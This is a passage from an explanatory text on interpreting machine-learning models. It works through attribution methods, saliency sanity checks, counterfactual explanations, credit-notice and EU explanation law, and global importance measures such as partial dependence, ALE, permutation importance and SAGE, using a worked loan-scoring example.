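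The method can also compare Ana with her colleague who scored 70. As debt and missed payment rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient for debt falls steadily from −10 to −20 and the gradient for missed payment from −15 to −25. Their averages, −15 and −20, equal the Shapley values for that comparison. The two methods don't always agree. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the first rises from 0 to 1 as the second rises from 0 to 3, integrated gradients credit the first with the whole output, while Shapley's rule credits each with half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer.

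Sundararajan and colleagues justify integrated gradients by axioms. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and have different outputs, that feature gets some credit. Plain gradients violate this axiom, as the saturated network shows. Implementation invariance requires that two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions. Many paths from baseline to input satisfy both axioms, but Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight line always treats interchangeable features alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove that the method is unique under four other sets of axioms.

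The axioms do not specify which baseline to use. For images, the usual choice is a completely black picture. The first bracket of the formula is then zero for every black pixel, so the pure black parts of a cat get no credit, however much the network relies on them.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, compares the input with a reference in a single backward pass. The analyst first runs the network on the reference input and records the activation of every unit. A second run, on the actual input, shows how far each activation has moved. For the saturated network, with (0, 0) as the reference, the records are:

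| Quantity | Reference | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b, each | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| z = 1 − a − b | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h = max(0, z) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| f = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | +1 |

DeepLIFT then gives each connection a multiplier, which it uses in place of a gradient. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight, so it is −1 from a to z and −1 from h to f. For a nonlinear step such as the one from z to h, the Rescale rule divides the difference in the output by the difference in the input, which gives −1 / −2 = ½. Multiplying along the path gives −1 × ½ × −1 = ½, and since a moved by 1, its contribution is ½. The contributions of a and b again add up to 1. The ordinary gradient from z to h is zero at this input, so using it would have made the whole product zero.

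DeepLIFT takes less computation than integrated gradients, but Sundararajan and colleagues object that it breaks implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. When a and b are nonnegative, max(0, a − 1 − b) and max(0, max(0, a − 1) − b) are the same function. At a = 3 and b = 1, both give 1. With a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule assigns 1.5 to a and −0.5 to b in the first version, but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 in both. An analyst using DeepLIFT might therefore report different reasons for the same output from two equivalent networks.

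### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. It is designed for convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly its pattern appears at each position. In the last convolutional layer, the patterns can be as complex as parts of objects, and the feature maps still show roughly where they are.

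Grad-CAM gives each feature map A^k a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score y over the map's Z positions:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A^k_ij

heatmap = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k)

Suppose a network has two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 for the class "cat". A position where the maps have values of 4 and 0 gets a heat of 2. A position with values of 1 and 5 gets −0.5, which the formula replaces with 0 because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only evidence in favour of the class. Software then stretches the grid of heat values over the image. The result is coarse because the grid has only 14 by 14 cells in some widely used networks.

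The weights depend on the class, so on a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for "cat" covers the cat and the one for "dog" covers the dog. Guided backpropagation, an older method that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gives sharper pictures but nearly identical ones for both classes. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the heatmap by the guided backpropagation picture to get Guided Grad-CAM, which is sharp and specific to a class.

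### Scrambling the network

An edge detector can produce a sharp, convincing outline of the right object without using any model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) therefore tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. The first replaces the network's weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down, and compares the new map with the original. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network has learned nothing about how images relate to their true labels, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one. The first test used Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and both tests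 used smaller networks that classify images of digits and clothing.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the tests run by Adebayo and colleagues because their maps changed when the weights or the labels did. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the signs, which distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, changed so much that the signed correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once. The outline remained because each attribution is the input's difference from the baseline multiplied by an average gradient. Scrambling the weights randomises the gradient, but the shape of the bird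 is already in the input. Adebayo and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT, but they note that it approximates a similar product.

### Criticism of the tests

A saliency map may look the same for trained and untrained networks even if the method that produced it is sensitive to the network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that most test images contain a single object in the middle. Even an untrained network may respond mainly to that object, so the two maps could rightly look alike. Yona and Greenfeld joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, into single images and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided backpropagation then marked the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one, so it passed the sanity check.

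Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further problems with testing a method by scrambling the network's layers and checking whether its map changes. First, a method that returned pure noise would score very well, because two noisy maps are nothing alike. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their good scores. Second, scrambling only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no set of upper layers can use it, so a faithful map will leave the lake blank both before and after the scrambling. When Binder and colleagues covered the regions that each map ranked highest and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients or integrated gradients.

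Both groups accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but their results undermine using the tests to rank methods or to reject a method based on a single task. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative.

### Findings from 2026

Researchers still use the weight test, with broadly similar results for Grad-CAM. *FedXCrop* (2026) applies it to a network that detects crop diseases, using 40 images of apple leaves. When only the final classifier was scrambled, the correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps was 0.39, and it fell below 0.2 as the scrambling reached the middle and early layers. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, kept a correlation of 0.75 to 0.81 until the scrambling went deeper. This partial pass matters because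 SmoothGrad had looked better than Grad-CAM at pointing to diseased spots.

The final heatmap can also hide differences between networks. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the routes credit takes back through the layers, as well as the final heatmaps. These routes differ clearly between trained and scrambled networks, even in some cases where the heatmaps look alike.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) present a stronger challenge in *Feature salience*. They tested whether attributions reveal that a network relies on a watermark, using networks trained to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, and in the third, none did. Only the networks trained on the first version could use the watermark as a clue. Their performance showed that they used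 it, falling from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The attributions barely reflected this. Integrated gradients and four other methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three groups. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in its importance, while its role in training, as a useful clue or an irrelevant mark, explained 2% to 3%.

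A heatmap may be right to give a watermark high importance even if the network has never seen one, because an unfamiliar mark may well disturb the output. The second group of networks is stronger evidence of a problem, because they performed almost equally well with and without watermarks, yet their maps still highlighted the watermark. The study is limited because Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the attributions, which had carried the information about the weights in the 2018 tests, and did not test Grad-CAM or DeepLIFT. But their result casts serious doubt on the common practice of finding a suspicious bright patch on a heatmap and concluding that the network has learned to rely on it. An analyst can check by removing the watermark and seeing whether the predictions change.

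Evidence about how well a method explains one type of network may not hold for another. Many image classifiers are now vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and combine information across them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. Grad-CAM and a variant scored highest on most networks when the test was whether the highlighted area of the heatmap fell inside a box drawn around the object. A stricter test using the object's exact outline showed that much of this lead came from the box's looser boundary.

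### Where the evidence is and what it is

Even a faithful heatmap shows only which parts of an image influenced the decision. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a photograph that their network labelled "tiger cat". The Grad-CAM heatmap covered the cat but did not make clear why the network had chosen that kind of cat, because the stripes, ears and fur colour all lie in the same place. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) notes that this becomes a problem when a person recognises something in the highlighted area other than what the model detected. A doctor who sees a tumour highlighted may assume that the network recognised it, when the network may have responded to a marker that a radiologist placed beside the tumour.

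Some methods try to divide the heatmap among the network's internal concepts. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) sends credit back through only selected channels of the network, so that each gets its own map. The simplest version treats each channel as one concept. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) first searches for concepts that matter for a class, then maps where each one appears in the image and how it contributes to the prediction. For the tiger cat, such a method could in principle give separate maps for stripes and ears. Someone must still check that a concept labelled "stripes" corresponds to stripes, and Elisha and colleagues propose two measures for this.

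## Reasons and counterfactuals for the person affected

Heatmaps and Shapley values mostly help people who are checking a model. Ana, who was refused a loan because of her score of 35, is more likely to ask whether the refusal was right and what she can do about it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, write that an explanation can help a person understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result next time. They argue that none of these requires explaining the model's internal logic.

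### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would change the model's decision. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant earning £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Ana has two short counterfactuals. She would score 55 without high debt, or 60 without a missed payment. Either change alone would reverse the refusal, but she can only make the first, because she cannot undo a missed payment.

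Wachter and colleagues find the changed input x′ by solving

argmin over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, y′ is the desired output, and d is the distance between the original input x and the changed input x′. λ sets how much reaching the target matters compared with staying close to x. In practice, software solves for x′ at one value of λ, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target. The method resembles training a network, except that it adjusts the input and holds the weights fixed.

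The recommended distance is

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much that feature usually varies between people. Dividing by it makes a change of £1,000 count for little if incomes vary widely. Adding absolute rather than squared differences favours counterfactuals that change only a few features.

In the loan example, half of the applicants have each feature, so every MAD is ½ and every change adds 2 to the distance. With a target of 50, the main candidates are:

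| Change | Score | Squared gap from 50 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35 | 225 | 0 |
| no high debt | 55 | 25 | 2 |
| no missed payment | 60 | 100 | 2 |
| neither problem | 70 | 400 | 4 |
| all three features | 50 | 0 | 6 |

When λ is between 0.01 and 0.16, the best answer is to remove the debt. Above 0.16, the best answer is to change all three features, because that gives a score of exactly 50, even though Ana would have to give up her high income. The squared gap penalises a score above the target as much as one below it, which makes no sense for a lender that approves every score of 50 or more. If only shortfalls count, removing the debt and removing the missed payment tie as the best answer. Calculating the distance would also involve dividing by zero if only a tenth of applicants had missed a payment, because the MAD for that feature would be 0.

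Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance matters, using a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for each of five students to get an average prediction. With an unweighted squared distance, the answers included fractional and negative values for race. Restricting race to its two recorded values produced averages of −1.6 and 8.4 for earlier grades. With the MAD-weighted distance and the same restriction, the answers changed only the exam score and, for the two Black students, their race.

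Those two answers are evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. The same network produced counterfactuals for the three white students that left race unchanged. A counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged therefore cannot show that the model ignored it.

### Choosing among counterfactuals

Ten yes/no features allow 1,023 changes to one input, and many of them may reverse the decision. Continuous features, such as income, allow infinitely many. Someone has to choose which changes to report, and four requirements commonly guide the choice.

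- Plausible: the changed input could belong to a real person or thing. Tiny changes to a photograph can flip a classifier's output while producing something unlike any real image.
- Sparse: it changes few features, so a person can take it in.
- Actionable: the person could make the change.
- Diverse: a set of counterfactuals offers different routes, in case one is closed.

These requirements can conflict with the purposes of an explanation. A filter for actionable changes would hide the missed payment from Ana because she can't change the past. But if the lender mistakenly recorded the payment as missed, it is the most useful thing she could learn, because correcting the record would raise her score to 60. The filter should therefore apply only to advice about the future, and an explanation meant to help her contest the decision should include anything that might be wrong.

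Even an actionable change can have side effects. Wachter and colleagues' method treats features as independent, because a realistic causal model of a person's circumstances is hard to build and explain. Suppose Ana clears her debt by selling the car she drives to her well-paid job, and then loses the job. Without the high income, she would score 35 again, even with no debt. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual can change related features together, such as income and career.

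A counterfactual can also become outdated when the lender retrains the model. If the penalty for a missed payment rises from 15 points to 25, Ana will score 45 after clearing her debt, and the lender will refuse her again. The original explanation was true of the old model, but she may have read it as a promise. The lender can reduce this risk by dating the explanation and saying how long it will be honoured.

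### Anchors

An anchor is a set of conditions under which a model almost always makes the same decision. The person affected meets these conditions, which might be "high debt and a missed payment". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed anchors in 2018 to show which other cases a local explanation applies to. An anchor's precision is the share of inputs meeting its conditions for which the model makes the same decision. Its coverage is the share of all inputs that meet the conditions.

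| Rule for Ana's refusal | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 50% | 100% |
| high debt | 75% | 50% |
| missed payment | 75% | 50% |
| high debt and missed payment | 100% | 25% |

The search starts with no conditions and adds them until the precision passes a chosen level, such as 95%. Among the rules that pass, it selects the one with the widest coverage. The software can't check every input to a large model, so it estimates precision from random samples. Ana's anchor is high debt and a missed payment, the same two features that earlier formed the minimal sufficient set for her refusal. She can learn from it that a different income would not have helped, but she would need a counterfactual to learn what would.

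A rule's precision depends on who else is in the population. If only a tenth of applicants had a high income, the rule "missed payment" would have a precision of 95%, because an applicant with a missed payment gets approved only with a high income and no high debt. The rule would qualify as Ana's anchor largely because most other applicants earn less than she does, even though at her income a missed payment alone would not have led to a refusal.

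### Adverse action notices in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give its reasons in an adverse action notice. The regulation, as reproduced by BankersOnline, requires specific reasons and does not allow the lender to state only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must disclose the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe factors that it actually scored. It may not omit any principal reason, although disclosing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. It need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

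The CFPB accepts several ways to pick the reasons. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. In the loan example, applicants with scores of 50 and 55 can represent that second group.

| Part of the score | Ana | Average of all | Ana's gap | Average of 50s and 55s | Ana's gap |
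|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| income | +20 | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| debt | −10 | −5 | −5 | 0 | −10 |
| missed payment | −15 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| having both problems | −10 | −2.5 | −7.5 | 0 | −10 |

Splitting the last row equally between debt and the missed payment gives Ana gaps of −8.75 for debt and −11.25 for the missed payment when she is compared with all applicants. These are her Shapley values. When she is compared with applicants who barely passed, the gaps are −15 and −12.5, so debt has the larger gap. Both methods are lawful, and both produce a notice listing the same two reasons.

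Feature attributions therefore suit this duty well if they describe the model correctly. Conditional Shapley values are unsuitable because they could list the reminder letter as a reason on Ana's notice, even though the model doesn't score it. A single counterfactual is also a poor basis for a notice. If the lender told Ana only that she would have qualified without high debt, it would omit her missed payment, which was also a principal reason.

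In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB told creditors not to use complex algorithms that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). A 2023 circular addressed whether lenders using AI could rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms when the listed reasons were inaccurate. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" on the same subject in May 2026, but the number and description so closely resemble those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03 that the report may be a mistake.

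The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, not from the circulars. An appendix to Regulation B on the CFPB's site still warns lenders that ticking the closest reason on a form is not enough if they used a different factor. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists the main changes that took effect on 21 July 2026. They concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, not notices. A lender still cannot excuse an inaccurate notice by saying that its model is complex.

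### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues wrote that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of certain automated decisions.

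Case C-203/22 began when a mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent her even showed very good credit standing. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she needed the formula, her value for each factor, the intervals within which data received the same value, and a list of scores covering the surrounding year.

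The Court of Justice instead required the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that she can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The explanation is meant to let her express her view and contest the decision. The Court added that, for a credit profile, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

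That last suggestion is close to an endorsement of counterfactuals, but one counterfactual would probably not be enough. Ana would not learn from "You would have qualified without high debt" that the lender also used her income and payment record. A better explanation would name all three features and give the result of changing each: 15 with a lower income, 55 without the debt and 60 without the missed payment.

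The words "actually applied" also require faithfulness. The counting rule from the first section would fail this test, even though it matches every decision. An explanation based on LIME could also fail, unless someone has checked that the surrogate fits the model.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right in the Dun & Bradstreet case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right that also covers decisions an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that credit scoring is a high-risk use. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's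 role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

A lender cannot meet this duty with a list of contributions alone. Suppose a loan officer saw Ana's score and then made the final decision. Shapley values would explain the score, but not whether the officer treated it as binding or what else the officer considered. The lender would also have to describe its own procedure.

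Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps that general date in Article 113 and postpones only sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include the logging duties. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not affect it. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a law firm's guide, also warns against assuming a blanket postponement.

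Two other provisions may nevertheless leave the right with little practical force for now. Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III and will not apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before then. Ana could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and that lawmakers did not change Article 86's start date. Article 111(2) is a clearer obstacle, because under it the Act generally covers high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. An old credit model that nobody redesigns could therefore stay outside Article 86 even after December 2027. Public authorities, however, have until August 2030 to bring their systems into line.

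Enforcement is also uncertain. Osborne Clarke's text does not list Article 86 among the provisions whose breach can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Member states can still set penalties for any infringement, and anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority. For a fully automated refusal, the GDPR right is currently safer to invoke.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies resist giving explanations partly to protect trade secrets. The Court of Justice ruled that a company can't decide for itself what to withhold on that ground. It must give the information it considers protected to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did.

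The risk to secrecy depends on the model and on how detailed the explanation is. The fuller explanation above gives Ana four scores: her own 35, and the 15, 55 and 60 that the changes would produce. If her colleague tells her about the 70, she can work out all five numbers in the loan formula, provided she knows its general form. Four scores from a network with millions of parameters would reveal almost nothing about its weights. A lender with a simple formula could protect it by reporting only whether each change would reverse the decision, which would still tell Ana what she needs to know.

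Explanations can also help applicants game the system. If Ana learns that high debt led to her refusal, she could borrow from a relative to clear the recorded debt just before reapplying and remain as likely to default as before. If she instead repays it from her earnings, her risk may fall, and the lender has no reason to object. The danger therefore comes from features that people can change on paper without changing their circumstances. Lenders can check the source of the money or choose measures that are harder to fake. In the United States, they may not omit a principal reason to prevent gaming, because the CFPB's interpretation forbids it.

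## Explaining how a whole model behaves

Ana needs an explanation of her own refusal, but a regulator deciding whether the lender should use the model needs to know how it treats applicants in general. The loan formula already shows this, so we can use it to check the results of methods designed for models that nobody can read. Most of these methods run the model on altered data and average the results. The average can hide differences between people, and the altered data can describe people who could not exist.

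### Partial dependence and individual curves

Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence in 2001. To apply it to debt, an analyst sets debt to "no" for every applicant in a dataset, leaves their other features alone, runs the model and averages the scores. The analyst then repeats this with debt set to "yes". For feature j and value x, the formula is

PD_j(x) = (1/N) Σ f(x, rest_i)

The sum runs over the N people in the data, and rest_i stands for person i's other features. For a numerical feature such as age, the analyst repeats the calculation at many values and plots the averages as a curve.

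| Applicant's other features | Score without high debt | Score with high debt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| low income, no missed payment | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| high income, no missed payment | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| low income, missed payment | 35 | 15 | −20 |
| high income, missed payment | 55 | 35 | −20 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 52.5 | 37.5 | −15 |

Partial dependence estimates that high debt lowers the score by 15 points on average. The drop is 10 points for applicants without a missed payment and 20 for those with one, so no individual score falls by 15. The average also depends on who applies. If only a tenth of applicants had missed a payment, the same formula would give an average drop of 11 points.

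*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed leaving out the averaging step and drawing one line per person, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The first four rows of the table are the ICE curves for debt. In a simulation with 1,000 cases, the outcome rose with one feature for half of the cases and fell with it for the other half. The partial dependence curve was almost flat, as if the feature did not matter, while the ICE curves split into a rising and a falling group.

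ICE curves that start at different heights can be hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also shift them to a common starting point. The four debt lines would then all start at 0, with two ending at −10 and two at −20. If a feature interacts with no other, the shifted curves coincide. In data on Boston house prices, partial dependence suggested that the age of a district's homes barely affected the predicted price. The shifted curves showed that predictions tended to rise with age in districts where homes had many rooms and to fall in the others. A plot with thousands of lines becomes unreadable. *VINE* (2019) also notes that ICE curves inherit the other weaknesses of partial dependence.

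### Impossible applicants and accumulated local effects

One of those weaknesses appears when features are correlated. Suppose another lender's model uses yearly income and monthly rent, and that for applicants like those in its training data it computes

score = 30 + income in £ thousands − 2 × rent in £ hundreds

Suppose three applicants earn £20,000, £40,000 and £60,000 a year and pay rent of £600, £1,200 and £1,800 a month. To find the partial dependence at an income of £20,000, the analyst has to combine that income with all three rents, including £1,800 a month, which comes to £21,600 a year and is more than the applicant would earn.

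The training data contained nobody like this, so a flexible model could return almost anything. If it happens to follow the formula and returns 14, partial dependence rises from 26 to 46 to 66 across the three incomes. If it returns 80, the averages are 48, 46 and 66, and a raise from £20,000 to £40,000 looks slightly harmful to an applicant.

Averaging the scores of real applicants at each income avoids impossible combinations but understates the effect of income. The averages are 38, 46 and 54, so the curve rises by only 8 points per £20,000. The model adds 20 points for the same increase, but people who earn more also pay more rent, which lowers their scores.

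Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid both problems here. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, describes the method, which Apley and Jingyu Zhu published in its final form in 2020. An analyst calculates the curve as follows:

1. Cut the feature's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of people in each.
2. For each person in an interval, run the model at the interval's upper and lower ends, keeping the person's other features, and take the difference.
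3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

In symbols,

ALE_j(x) = Σ over intervals k up to x of (1/n_k) Σ over people i in k of [f(z_k, rest_i) − f(z_(k−1), rest_i)] − constant

Here n_k is the number of people in interval k, and z_(k−1) and z_k are its ends. With income intervals of £20,000–40,000 and £40,000–60,000, the applicants who pay £600 and £1,200 in rent fall in the first interval, and the one who pays £1,800 falls in the second. Every difference is 20 points, so the curve rises by 20 in each interval. Rent cancels out because each subtraction uses the same person's rent in both scores, and the model never scores someone with an income of £20,000 and a rent of £1,800.

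Apley tested ALE on 200 cases with two closely correlated features, where the true outcome was the first feature plus the square of the second. For a decision tree fitted to these data, the ALE curves were close to the true effects, while the partial dependence curves were badly wrong at low values. ALE also needs only two model runs per person, whereas partial dependence needs one for every point on the curve, so a curve with 50 points takes 25 times as many runs. *BRP-GABLE* (2026) presents a rule-based prediction method and uses ALE with 20 intervals to show how the method's predictions change with each continuous feature.

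ALE limits unrealistic combinations but does not eliminate them. In the example, it still moves the applicant with the highest rent down to an income of £40,000, over half of which would go on rent. Narrower intervals would help but would leave fewer people in each. With a yes/no feature such as high debt, one step covers the whole range, so ALE gives the same result as partial dependence. Like any single curve, an ALE curve can hide interactions. If a model multiplies two positively correlated features, the partial dependence curve for each can be flat while the ALE curve is U-shaped. Apley considers it unclear whether either curve means much on its own.

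### Permutation importance

A curve shows the shape of one feature's effect. To rank many features, analysts often use permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, models that combine many decision trees. The analyst shuffles one feature's column in the data, so that each person gets someone else's value, and measures how much worse the predictions become:

importance of j = average error with column j shuffled − average error with the original data

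Suppose the true outcome, such as a later measure of how well each applicant repaid, exactly equals the loan model's score, so the error is zero before shuffling. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that a feature's importance under squared error is then the average squared change in the model's output when that feature is shuffled.

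Shuffling changes an applicant's debt status half of the time, and each change moves the score by 10 or 20 points. The squares of these movements, 100 and 400, average 250. The importance of debt is half of that, 125, because the score stays the same when the debt status does. The same calculation gives 200 for income and 212.5 for a missed payment.

Permutation importance measures how much a feature contributes to accuracy, which can differ from how much the model uses it. If debt were unrelated to both repayment and the other features, shuffling it would not change the average error, so its importance would be zero even though the model subtracted points for it.

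Shuffling also creates impossible combinations of feature values. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that shuffling pregnancy status in data that include sex means testing the model on pregnant men. They simulated an outcome that depended on ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. These two should have tied in importance with three others that had the same coefficient. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above those three, and often above a feature with a larger coefficient. Linear models ranked all the features correctly, because a fitted straight line extends sensibly into regions without data.

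A linear model with interaction terms has no such protection. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted one to the Boston house prices. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots gave that feature an importance of about 220, but shuffling only the part that the other features could not predict gave it an importance of 0.72. A random forest on the same data was much less affected. SHAP had a similar problem with the linear model, assigning the property tax rate a contribution of 448 for a house with a predicted value of 6, because the calculation included absurd intermediate predictions, one of them about −1,000.

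Restricted shuffling can understate a feature's importance. Suppose the data include whether the lender sent a reminder letter, which it does after every missed payment. Shuffling missed payments only among people with the same letter status would change nothing, so missed payments would get zero importance even though the model relies on them. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider this no less serious than the problem that restricted shuffling solves. In a linear model with two correlated features, restricted shuffling multiplies the importance of each by 1 − ρ², where ρ is their correlation, so at a correlation of 0.9 each loses 81% of its importance.

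Zhu and Apley instead propose measures based on ALE, which add up small local changes and so avoid both extrapolating far from the data and deflating importance. Borgonovo and colleagues found that simpler ALE-based measures missed the correct values in Hooker and Mentch's simulation, but their comparison treated the deflated values as correct. The dispute is therefore partly about what importance means. Restricted shuffling measures the information that only a given feature supplies, while Zhu and Apley want to measure how strongly the formula responds to that feature.

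All of these figures describe a single model. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) shows that models with similar accuracy can rely on the same feature to very different degrees, and it proposes reporting the range of that feature's importance across those models. For example, if a reminder letter follows every missed payment and is sent for no other reason, a loan model could use the letter instead of the missed payment and give every applicant the same score as before, but the missed payment would have no importance in that model.

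### Global SHAP and SAGE

Analysts can also build a ranking from the Shapley values of individual applicants. The plain average is useless for this. Income contributes +10 for half of the applicants and −10 for the other half, so its average is zero, and the same is true of every other feature. The usual solution is to average the absolute values:

I_j = (1/N) Σ |φ_j(x_i)|

The Shapley values for debt are −8.75 or −6.25 for applicants who have debt and +8.75 or +6.25 for those who don't, so the mean absolute value is 7.5.

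| Measure | Income | Debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in squared error after shuffling | 200 | 125 | 212.5 |
| Rise in absolute error after shuffling | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |
| SAGE value, with squared error | 100 | 59.4 | 103.1 |

Permutation importance with squared error ranks a missed payment first, while mean absolute Shapley values rank it equal to income. The rankings differ because squaring gives extra weight to effects that vary. Changing someone's income always moves the score by 20 points, and changing their payment record moves it by 15 or 25, which also averages 20. But the average of 15² and 25² is 425, while 20² is 400. With absolute error, permutation importance gives the same figures as the Shapley values. Neither ranking is wrong, but anyone who calls one feature "most important" in a report should say how they measured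 importance.

Mean absolute values also lose the property that made Shapley values attractive, which is that they add up. The three figures total 27.5, but the average applicant's score is only 13.75 points from 45. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced SAGE to restore it. SAGE applies Shapley's rule to the model's accuracy instead of its output. The value of a set of features S is the reduction in error from knowing them:

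v(S) = error when predicting the average for everyone − error when using only the features in S

If the true outcome again equals the score, predicting 45 for every applicant gives an average squared error of 262.5. Giving the model only an applicant's debt reduces this error by 56.25. Adding debt when the model already has the missed payment reduces it by 62.5, because the model can then account for the joint penalty. Averaging debt's reductions over all orders of adding the features gives it a SAGE value of 59.4, and the three features' SAGE values add up to 262.5.

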